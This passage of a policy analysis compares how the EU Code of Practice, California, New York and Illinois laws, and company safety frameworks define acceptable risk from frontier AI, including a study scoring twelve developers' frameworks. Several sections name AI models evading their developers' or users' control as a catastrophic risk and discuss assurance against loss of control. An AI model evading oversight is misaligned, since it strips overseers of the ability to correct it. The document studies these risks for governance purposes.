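A developer can also write a criterion that turns the adequacy benchmark back into best practice. One version of METR's example has a cyber tier for models that can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. A developer must have security good enough to stop most thieves before it builds such a model, and must check customers' identities before giving them access to its advanced hacking abilities. If a framework treats the risk as acceptable once the listed mitigations are in place, a model with those mitigations would pass without anyone asking again whether they are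 good enough. METR warns that its sample mitigations may not be sufficient for their tiers.

The Code puts some limits on this. Signatories must justify how their criteria ensure that risks are acceptable, and pointing to common practice would be a poor justification. They must also keep their frameworks at least state of the art. But these are duties to give good reasons, and the Code gives officials no figure, or even a method of arriving at one, to test those reasons against.

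CSET accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that they must choose in advance and so cannot adjust it just before a release. This is too optimistic, because signatories may update their frameworks if they record what they changed and why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it internally. A developer under commercial pressure could raise the level of risk it accepts, write an explanation and release the model. Outsiders might never learn of the change, since signatories have to publish only summaries, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. The advance commitment is still useful because it leaves a written record that the AI Office can question.

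Fraser and Bello y Villarino's demand for civic legitimacy applies more strongly here than to the high-risk systems they wrote about. The people who would suffer from a biological attack have no say in how much risk of one is acceptable. The Code calls for signatories to disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed, but does not require them to consult anyone.

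A company may be the only body with enough information to write workable criteria while the science is this young, and the drafters had to produce something that companies would sign voluntarily. These are good reasons to let providers write the first version, but weaker reasons to leave their choices in place once the AI Office has read a dozen frameworks and can compare them. The Office could then publish guidance on how much risk is too much, and the chapter's recitals already call for signatories to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance.

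### Rules that compare one model with another

Some parts of the Code reduce a provider's duties if its model is no more dangerous than another model. These parts are based on marginal risk, whereas the main procedure is based on the absolute risk of the provider's own model.

The broadest of these rules uses a "safe reference model". A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

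- The provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm.
- It scores no higher on quick tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk.
- Nothing else suggests a material increase in risk.

The provider of such a model can skip independent outside evaluation before release, and need not give outside evaluators access afterwards or publish a summary of its report.

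This saves unnecessary work when a company releases a smaller version of a model it has already assessed. But a reference model need not have completed the Code's full assessment. It can also qualify if it was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Providers of models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. A new model can therefore be compared with one that nobody has assessed under the Code.

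Risk can also build up over successive comparisons. The Code lets providers disregard minor gains in ability that cause no material increase in risk. Suppose a provider regards a 10% increase in risk as immaterial, and each new model is 10% riskier than the last and becomes the reference for the next. After ten models the risk is about 2.6 times its starting level (1.1^10), though no single comparison has shown a material increase. This should not continue indefinitely, because a provider must allow a wide safety margin for uncertainty and each model still needs its own acceptance decision. But no independent evaluators would be involved in the meantime, and they are the people most likely to notice the increase. If a reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

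The Code exempts a model from its entire security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one other whose parameters anyone can download. Whoever has a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model. The reasoning is that a thief has no motive to steal a model when a better one is free.

This is a good argument where theft is concerned, since guarding a model that adds nothing to what criminals already have would be wasteful. But the exemption applies no matter how dangerous the free model is. If a company released a model capable of helping to design a weapon, every provider with a slightly weaker model could drop the Code's security measures, even though their models were no safer than before. The text also does not explain whether "inferior" covers a model that is weaker in general but stronger in biology, which a thief interested in biology would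 still want.

### What changed from the third draft

The European Commission published the last full draft, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), in March 2025, four months before the final text. The drafters then changed both benchmarks and merged the draft's sixteen safety and security commitments into ten.

Under the final wording, signatories proceed only if the risks are acceptable, a much firmer stop rule than the draft's. In the draft, they committed to using their risk assessment "to inform the decision" on whether to proceed. If the risk was unacceptable, they had to take appropriate steps, which might include withholding the model or "otherwise" addressing the risk, and at minimum they had to follow their own frameworks.

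However, the draft was more explicit about what happens when no known method is good enough. It required each framework to include at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, particularly without mitigations, and to state where appropriate that mitigations for a tier "do not yet exist". Its example, whose details it did not endorse, was a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at or below the cost of human experts. Before a model reached that tier, its developer would need security at the fourth level of a RAND scale, which the draft noted did not yet exist and was still being researched. A developer that adopted the tier would have had to acknowledge in writing that it could not yet safely build the model. The final text requires only that the framework include a tier the model has not reached.

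The Code's best-practice requirements became weaker between the draft and the final version. The draft required safety mitigations to be state of the art as well as proportionate, and signatories had to reduce risk to an acceptable level "and further reduce systemic risk as appropriate". Even when a risk was acceptable, they had to consider whether the remaining risk needed more mitigation. This requirement was the closest the drafters came to the British approach, and the final version omits it. However, the draft also said that state-of-the-art mitigations need not always reduce every risk to the greatest extent possible.

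The draft set minimum security at RAND's third level, which is meant to stop well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The final text lets each signatory define its own security goal, but that goal must at least cover insiders and outside teams of roughly ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The final text also adds an exemption for models weaker than a freely available one.

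The drafters also widened the comparison with safe models. The draft let a provider reuse earlier analysis only for a model derived directly from a safe one, for example by further training, and the safe model had to have passed the Code's own assessment. The drafters warned that defining similar models too broadly could open "a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback. The final version nevertheless drops the requirement of direct descent and allows comparison with unassessed models from before July 2025. It partly compensates by requiring tests of abilities relevant to each risk, where the draft relied on tests of general ability.

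The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, described the third draft as a useful compliance tool for companies rather than a way of "robustly raising the bar". CSET thought the final chapter went far beyond current industry practice. They could both be right, because the Code requires much more assessment and documentation than most developers had been doing but does not require any of them to accept less risk than they would have chosen.

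### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, according to *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI.

Signing is voluntary, but a provider that does not sign still has to convince the Commission that it has other adequate means of meeting Article 55. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more predictability, because it will focus on whether they follow the Code. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity" for companies that follow harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, so CSET overstates the benefit to signatories by calling it that. The third draft's preamble also stated that following the Code is not conclusive evidence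 of obeying the law.

The stop rule may not bind companies that have not signed the Code. The Commission says that the Code neither creates obligations nor extends those in the Act. If so, either the duty in Article 55 to "mitigate" systemic risk already means reducing it to an acceptable level, or the stop rule is an extra commitment that signatories have made voluntarily. A non-signatory such as Meta could argue that mitigating a risk only means reducing it, and that it has done so. The Commission would have the stronger argument if the remaining risk were extreme, because a duty to mitigate that left a catastrophe likely would achieve very little. In less extreme cases, the wording of Article 55 gives a court little guidance.

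During the Code's first year, until 2 August 2026, the AI Office would not treat signatories as having broken the Code or the Act if they had not yet implemented every commitment. Since that date, the Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 with fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, run its own evaluations of models, and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require the provider to add mitigations.

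Under these powers, the provider's judgment about acceptable risk is not necessarily final. The risk that would justify using them is undefined, so the Commission would have to develop a definition case by case, as American regulators did with "adequate protection". Before it imposes a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. Decisions about a company's acceptance criteria are therefore likely to take some time.

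Much depends on whether the AI Office's staff can recognise a weak justification. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter urged the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people and to change how it recruits and pays them. They said that nobody in the Office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. The drafters evidently knew that the measurements behind their acceptability test might not support it, since they called the state of the art in systemic risk assessment "under-developed" in their third draft.

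The chairs also warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. Besides adding to the workload, this could weaken the benchmark. Best practice is what providers accept among themselves, so it could become less demanding if the group grew from a dozen leading developers to a hundred companies with fewer resources. That would lower the bar the state of the art has to exceed.

The Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. The chairs asked for a regular schedule and, in rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. Under the third draft's preamble, an update would apply only to companies that signed it, so a company could decline a stricter version. Harmonised standards would eventually take over the Code's role. They could set a common ceiling on risk, which the Code lacks, but a standards committee, which usually includes company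 experts, would have to agree on it.

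## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures acted on frontier AI before Congress did. Lawmakers in California and New York each passed a bill to bar developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in September 2024, and New York replaced its version in March 2026. Both states' current laws, and a similar one in Illinois, mainly require developers to publish their safety practices and follow them. This duty is weaker than one based on either benchmark, because developers decide what their practices are.

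### The release bar in California's SB 1047

Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. It was aimed at "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), imposed duties at two stages:

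- Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely.
- Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and "take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards".

A separate clause barred release or use altogether if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable critical harm.

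The duty of care came from negligence law. The bill listed considerations for deciding whether a developer had been careful enough, including how the quality of its protocol compared with those of developers with comparably powerful models. These considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not win simply by matching its rivals, a position Judge Learned Hand had also taken in a case about tugs without radios.

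The release bar applied to unreasonable risk and did not mention care. In the invented example, the capable model still poses a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year after its developer has applied every known safeguard. The developer has probably taken reasonable care, but California's attorney general could have asked a court to stop the release because the remaining risk was unreasonable. Unlike ordinary negligence law, the bar would have made a court consider whether the developer should release the model at all.

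It is uncertain how strict the bar would have been, because "unreasonable" sets no numerical limit. A court could have found a risk of 1 in 10,000 reasonable given the model's benefits. It could also have found the risk reasonable because no developer protected such models better, which would have reduced the bar to best practice. The list of considerations applied only to reasonable care, so the text left open whether a comparison with rivals also counted under this bar.

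SB 1047 required a senior officer of each developer to sign an annual statement that included an assessment of the risk that complying with the developer's own safety protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent critical harm. But the first statement could be submitted up to 30 days after release, and the developer needed no approval to release the model. The bill's prohibition also did not apply to training. In this respect the bill resembled the American nuclear rule that let a company build a reactor before anyone had found it safe to run.

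The maximum financial penalty for a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for a later violation. For the cheapest model covered, these limits were about $10 million and $30 million.

### The argument over the veto

Fortune (2024) reported "vocal pushback" from Silicon Valley before the final vote. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the bill would apply to every large-scale model regardless of its potential for harm. In his veto message, Newsom similarly objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, not by whether they were used in high-risk settings, and warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

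The first complaint is partly right. The developer of a large but harmless model would have had to write a protocol, pay for an annual audit and build a shutdown mechanism. But the ban on release would not have affected such a model, because it applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk.

The point about small models is true, but it is a better argument for a broader bill than for a veto. The law that Newsom signed a year later has the same gap, because it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

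The release bar was hardest on developers that publish their models' parameters. It covered harm from modified copies as well as from the original, so these developers would have had to judge before release what others might do with a model that nobody could recall. Opponents could reasonably say that this would discourage open models. But modified copies do pose a real risk, and a rule that ignored them would be easy to evade.

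Developers already owe reasonable care under tort law, but SB 1047 would have let a public official act before anyone was hurt. Its bar on release would also have covered cases in which careful conduct was not enough. These were reasons to support the bill even if it did not create a demanding new standard.

### SB 53: publish a framework and follow it

After the veto, Newsom convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to implement the group's recommendations. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as much narrower than SB 1047 and called it "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

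SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online collection of AI laws, the framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. Two of them bear on the benchmarks:

- The first is incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into the framework.
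- The other is reviewing "adequacy of mitigations" when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

SB 53 mentions both best practice and adequacy but requires neither. A developer that adopted very few industry standards and described its approach accurately would probably comply. The statute does not define "adequacy" or specify what happens if a developer's review finds its mitigations inadequate.

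Suppose two developers each have the capable model from the example, with a remaining risk of 1 in 10,000. The first has promised in its framework never to release a model above 1 in 100,000. The second has promised only that senior staff will review the mitigations and then decide whether to release. If both release, only the first breaks the law, though the public faces the same danger from each. SB 1047 would have treated the two releases alike. Under SB 53, a developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to remove firm commitments from its framework.

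A developer can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could raise its ceiling on the day of a release and explain the decision a month later.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

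- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition specifies how large the harm must be but describes its probability only as "material". It identifies the dangers that a framework must address, and a developer may lawfully release a model that poses a catastrophic risk as defined. The words "single incident" exclude harm that accumulates across separate incidents. If a model committed a thousand unconnected frauds of $2 million each, the total would be $2 billion, but no single fraud would come near the threshold.

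One exclusion is based on marginal risk. Information from a model does not count if the public can get it in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the law's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. A developer can therefore point to a textbook but not to a competitor's chatbot. SB 1047 had a looser version that ruled out only other models covered by the bill as sources, so a developer could have pointed to a small model below the cost threshold.

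California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the large-developer category. Penalties can apply when a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report that their employer's activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, even if the employer has broken no rule. However, the attorney general could not seek a penalty under SB 53 for the danger alone.

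The law has some force because it prohibits false statements. A developer whose tests show a serious danger cannot legally tell the public that the danger is small, and investors, customers and journalists may react to an honest report. But a developer that honestly disclosed a high risk and then released the model would still comply.

### How New York lost its release bar

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began closer to SB 1047. The version the legislature passed in 2025 required large developers to have appropriate safeguards to prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and barred them from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage.

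This bar had a gap for misuse. Harm inflicted by another person counted as critical harm only if it was foreseeable, if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, and if someone could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it through "alternative design, or security measures, or safety protocols". If a terrorist got around the best safeguards that anyone knew how to build, the developer could argue that nobody could reasonably have prevented the harm, so the bar did not apply. For misuse, the bar could therefore have required only best practice. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act has a similar limitation. A prosecutor might have replied that building a less capable model was an "alternative design". The gap did not affect harm that a model caused on its own.

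Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature. She wrote in her memorandum that she was signing "on the basis of this agreement", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The amending bill, introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) in January, repealed and replaced the whole article. It became law on 27 March 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

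The final Act dropped both the release bar and the duty to implement appropriate safeguards. The new article copies most of SB 53, including its definition of catastrophic risk, but is stricter in a few places. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, and developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final Act also omits the independent audits included in earlier drafts.

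| Text | Limit on risk | Duty about practices | Highest penalty, first and later violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No release or use at unreasonable risk | Reasonable care, with industry best practices taken into account | 10%, then 30%, of training compute cost |
| SB 53 | None | Publish and follow own framework | $1 million each |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | No deployment at unreasonable risk | Written protocol and appropriate safeguards | $10 million, then $30 million |
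| RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | None | Publish and follow own framework, described in detail | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York still has one bar on deployment. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and pays its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about risk. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

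A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the Act and can make rules to implement it. The Act's examples of additional rules the office may consider all concern reporting and publication. The office could use this power to learn much more about how developers decide that a risk is acceptable. Using it to impose a ceiling on risk would invite a legal challenge, since the legislature had just removed one.

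### What auditors check

Illinois added outside verification with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Cooley (2026) calls this a shift away from relying only on documents that developers write about themselves. The audit and framework duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

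An audit is only as demanding as the rules the auditor applies. Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that SB 315 is modelled substantially on the California and New York laws, including the duty to adopt a framework. An auditor who checks compliance with such a duty can discover that a developer skipped tests it had promised to run or released a model without the review its framework required. These findings are valuable, and outsiders could hardly make them without access to the company. But if the framework allows a risk of 3 in 10,000, a model with that level of risk passes the audit.

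SB 1047 would have given auditors a harder job. They too would have audited compliance, but the section they had to check included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. To audit it honestly, they would have had to judge whether a model's risk was unreasonable.

California took a different approach to verification in SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". To qualify, an organisation must show that it can assess the risks of an AI system. It proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods in its application. The agency must consider existing standards and best practices in writing the criteria, and must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI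 companies.

These organisations could therefore examine the risk itself, which an auditor limited to a developer's own framework could not do. However, the statute sets no level of risk for them to apply, and developers do not have to hire them. A developer may pay market rates for its own assessment, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. It can still choose which designated organisation to hire, so those with strict methods may get fewer customers. The agency can counter this only if it sets demanding criteria and is willing to end the designation of organisations that do poor work. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

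An earlier version of SB 813 included a legal presumption that might have protected developers from liability in civil actions involving their certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. This was close to the safe harbour that worried van der Merwe and colleagues. Under the enacted version, an audit that follows an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, and a court can treat it as it treats compliance with industry custom. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make anyone liable.

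Some legislators still want to offer developers more protection. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, would treat a developer with a suitable safety protocol as having met one of the bill's requirements if the developer agreed to be bound by safety rules adopted under the EU AI Act's article on codes of practice.

### How OpenAI complies

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). The document is both the company's framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it needs under the EU Code. OpenAI still bases its internal decisions on a separate policy, the Preparedness Framework, which in some respects goes beyond the law.

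The document sorts models into three capability tiers for each of three dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A model reaches the second biological and chemical tier if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. Fixing the comparison at 2021 is sensible because it stops OpenAI from arguing that its model adds little to what competitors released last month. The tiers for loss of control are mostly "exploratory", and the document does not yet have tiers for harmful manipulation.

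The document also commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless additional mitigations "sufficiently minimize risk". SB 53 contains no such rule, but it penalises a developer that breaks its own framework. Because OpenAI uses one document for both jurisdictions, California's attorney general can in effect enforce the Code's adequacy test against the company.

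OpenAI's standard of acceptable risk would be difficult to enforce because the company publishes no figure for it. OpenAI judges the remaining risk by whether its safeguards are sufficient, and it designs the safeguards to bring risk down to acceptable levels, so an outsider has no independent measure of either. It also decides whether a model has reached a tier by making a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. An attorney general could win if records showed that staff had judged a risk unacceptable and executives had released the model anyway, but winning would be much harder if the company had persuaded itself that the risk was acceptable.

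The commitment is also narrower than the Code's, which covers development and internal use as well as release. Under OpenAI's document, a model with acceptable risk may be approved for continued development and internal use, but the explicit prohibition covers only deployment. It applies to internally deployed models only in some cases, in relation to the risk that a model evades human oversight.

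OpenAI's choices show that a disclosure law can lead a developer to promise more than the law requires. But OpenAI had already signed the Code. A developer that had not signed could meet California's requirements without a stop rule.

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because they are similar and developers of frontier models operate in all three states. A federal law could override them, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it.

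*The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), a September 2026 post by OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls on Congress to adopt mandatory national rules and says that several serious proposals are taking shape there. The federal framework Lehane describes would include common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, national preparedness, and measures of progress towards AI systems that improve themselves. None of these sets a level of acceptable risk. Lehane also calls on governments to establish "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, and argues that meeting them should take priority over making models more capable. A statute that did this would set an adequacy benchmark, but he does not propose where to set the bars or who should judge whether a developer has met them.

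The White House has so far preferred a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, which could help directors learn when staff are ignoring company policy. It does not commit companies to a specific limit on risk, so an external auditor would again have to judge a company mainly by its own rules.

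## Twelve developers' safety frameworks scored against risk-management criteria

California, New York and Illinois require developers to follow safety frameworks they write themselves, and the EU Code lets each signatory set its own limit on risk. The protection these rules provide therefore depends on what the frameworks contain. Most of the frameworks exist because of a promise companies made in South Korea in 2024.

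### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the voluntary commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The UK government, which announced the commitments jointly with South Korea, said each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, as reproduced by AGORA (2024), contains both benchmarks. The companies agreed to "implement current best practices", such as having skilled attackers test their models and guarding unreleased models against theft. They also agreed to continue with a model only if they judge that its residual risk would stay below the thresholds they set for intolerable risk. In the extreme, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risk below those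 thresholds.

In the invented example, this promise would stop the developer of the capable model, because the developer's best measures leave the risk above the ceiling. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its model has crossed them. A company can define its thresholds by a model's abilities, by the safeguards or by an estimate of risk. Under the text, companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and make it possible to assess whether a model has crossed them. A company may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

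### How the study scored the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published under the commitments. The team worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. They listed six other signatories that had published no framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

The researchers took their 65 criteria from the risk-management framework of Campos and colleagues, which adapts methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Three people worked on both papers. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total:

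- Risk identification covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and modelling how a danger could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation covers the amount of risk a company will tolerate, the thresholds that follow from it, and a policy of halting if safeguards fall short.
- Risk treatment covers the mitigations themselves and the monitoring that shows whether they still work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, board oversight and openness.

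Each framework received a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 0 meant the framework did not mention the subject, 25% meant it gave sparse details, and 100% meant its treatment was exemplary. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than wording such as "we will". One researcher did the initial scoring for three groups of criteria and another did it for governance, then two more checked all 780 scores for consistency. The team weighted the criteria by its own view of their importance and published its reasons for every score.

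| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
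| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% | 18% |

One criterion, close to the Seoul promise, is whether a company has a policy of pausing development when it cannot achieve the safeguards that a capability threshold requires. No framework scored above 50%, and eight scored 25% or less. OpenAI committed to halting development at its highest threshold but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Meta committed to stopping only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so the commitment would not apply to a dangerous model if a rival's model already enabled the same attack.

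Stelling and colleagues also followed two frameworks through revisions in 2025. xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many places and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind removed a numerical example of what counted as a dangerous acceleration of AI research, and added a provision for comparing the risk from its models with the risk from competitors' models. They found no clear justification for these changes, although signatories to the Seoul text promised to give reasons. Some of the revisions may have been sensible, since a company can learn that an earlier commitment was badly designed, but outsiders could not tell which ones were.

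### Where the best practices run out

The study's "peer ceiling" combines the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion, using the same weights. A developer that adopted every leading practice of its peers would score 54%, three times the median.

The largest improvement would be in governance, where the median is 20% and the peer ceiling is 75%. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, has a management committee for AI risk. OpenAI has an internal advisory group that reviews safeguards, and its board has a safety committee. Anthropic has an executive responsible for carrying out its policy. Banks and nuclear operators have used arrangements like these for decades, so a rule requiring developers to match the best of their peers could improve governance a good deal without new science.

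The remaining 46 points matter more to the choice of benchmark, because no peer has earned them. Multiplying each shortfall by its weight shows where they are.

| Criteria | Share of total weight | Peer ceiling | Points missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a tolerated risk into thresholds for models and safeguards | 16.3% | 48% | 8.5 |
| Setting the tolerated risk | 8.8% | 23% | 6.7 |
| Governance | 25% | 75% | 6.3 |
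| Monitoring models and safeguards | 12.5% | 56% | 5.5 |
| Modelling how harm would happen | 10% | 49% | 5.1 |
| Searching for unknown risks | 5% | 10% | 4.5 |
| Covering known risks | 10% | 63% | 3.7 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4.4% | 40% | 2.6 |
| Assurance against loss of control | 3.8% | 38% | 2.3 |
| Security against theft | 4.4% | 74% | 1.1 |

The criteria for setting a tolerated risk and deriving thresholds from it account for about a third of the missing points. Some companies describe the outcomes they want to prevent. Meta lists catastrophic outcomes for each type of danger, and OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But no company states what probability of such an outcome it would accept, or sets a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the highest share of attacks that may succeed.

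Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies may be weak on risk analysis because the methods do not exist yet. This explains the poor modelling well, but not the absence of a ceiling on tolerable risk. British regulators published figures for tolerable risk without knowing the exact risk from each plant, and an AI developer could do the same. It would then have the harder task of showing that its model's risk was below the figure, so a company might prefer not to publish one.

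The frameworks also neglect the search for unknown risks, although such work is possible. Nine of the twelve scored zero on it, and none scored above 10%. Yet Anthropic's researchers published work on open-ended testing for unforeseen problems in 2022, and an early version of OpenAI's framework had a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk.

Loss of control is different because companies may not know what to promise. The median score for assurance, meaning positive evidence that a dangerous model will not act against its operators, was 6%. OpenAI listed conditions a safe model should satisfy, and Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". Stelling and colleagues accept that this may reflect honest uncertainty about an open research problem.

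A duty to match what peers already do would not help where every developer neglects a known method, or where no method is known. Under the German "state of science and technology" standard, an authority could require open-ended testing because researchers have shown how to do it, even if no company has adopted it. Where nobody knows a method, only a rule requiring developers to stop would have any effect.

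### How much weight the 54% can bear

The 54% ceiling depends on the criteria, which the researchers chose as an aspirational standard, and does not measure how much risk the best practices remove. Doubling the weight on governance would raise the ceiling only to 58%, and doubling the weight on risk analysis would lower it only to 51%. It is more sensitive to the scoring scale, because a judge who was slightly more generous in choosing between 25% and 50% would raise many scores at once. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which finished third, though the published reasoning lets readers check for favouritism.

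The researchers scored companies' documents without examining their conduct. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report its framework had promised. A company with careful staff and a thin document could do better in practice than its score suggests. The composite has a similar problem, since 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the five the researchers regard as leading on capabilities. Those companies may find ambitious promises easier to make because their models seldom require them to act on those promises. One company's arrangements also might not work at another.

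Developers earn points mostly for having a process, whatever its quality. A company could score well for a clearly defined capability threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. Safeguards against theft, misuse and loss of control carry only an eighth of the total weight. If a developer at the peer ceiling invented and fully documented perfect safeguards, its score would rise only from 54% to about 60%, even though the danger from its models might almost disappear. Cohere scored lowest and Anthropic highest, but Cohere could pose less risk if its models are much less capable.

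An adequacy benchmark needs a maximum tolerated probability of catastrophe and a demonstration that safeguards keep the risk below it. The study supports the narrower conclusion that even the most cautious document one could assemble from existing frameworks would lack both.

The scores also apply only to the versions assessed. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which the company replaced in February 2026 with a version that dropped its promise to pause regardless of what competitors do.

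### The AI Safety Index in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent events and extends beyond the frameworks. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and companies' answers to a survey. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averages the experts' grades.

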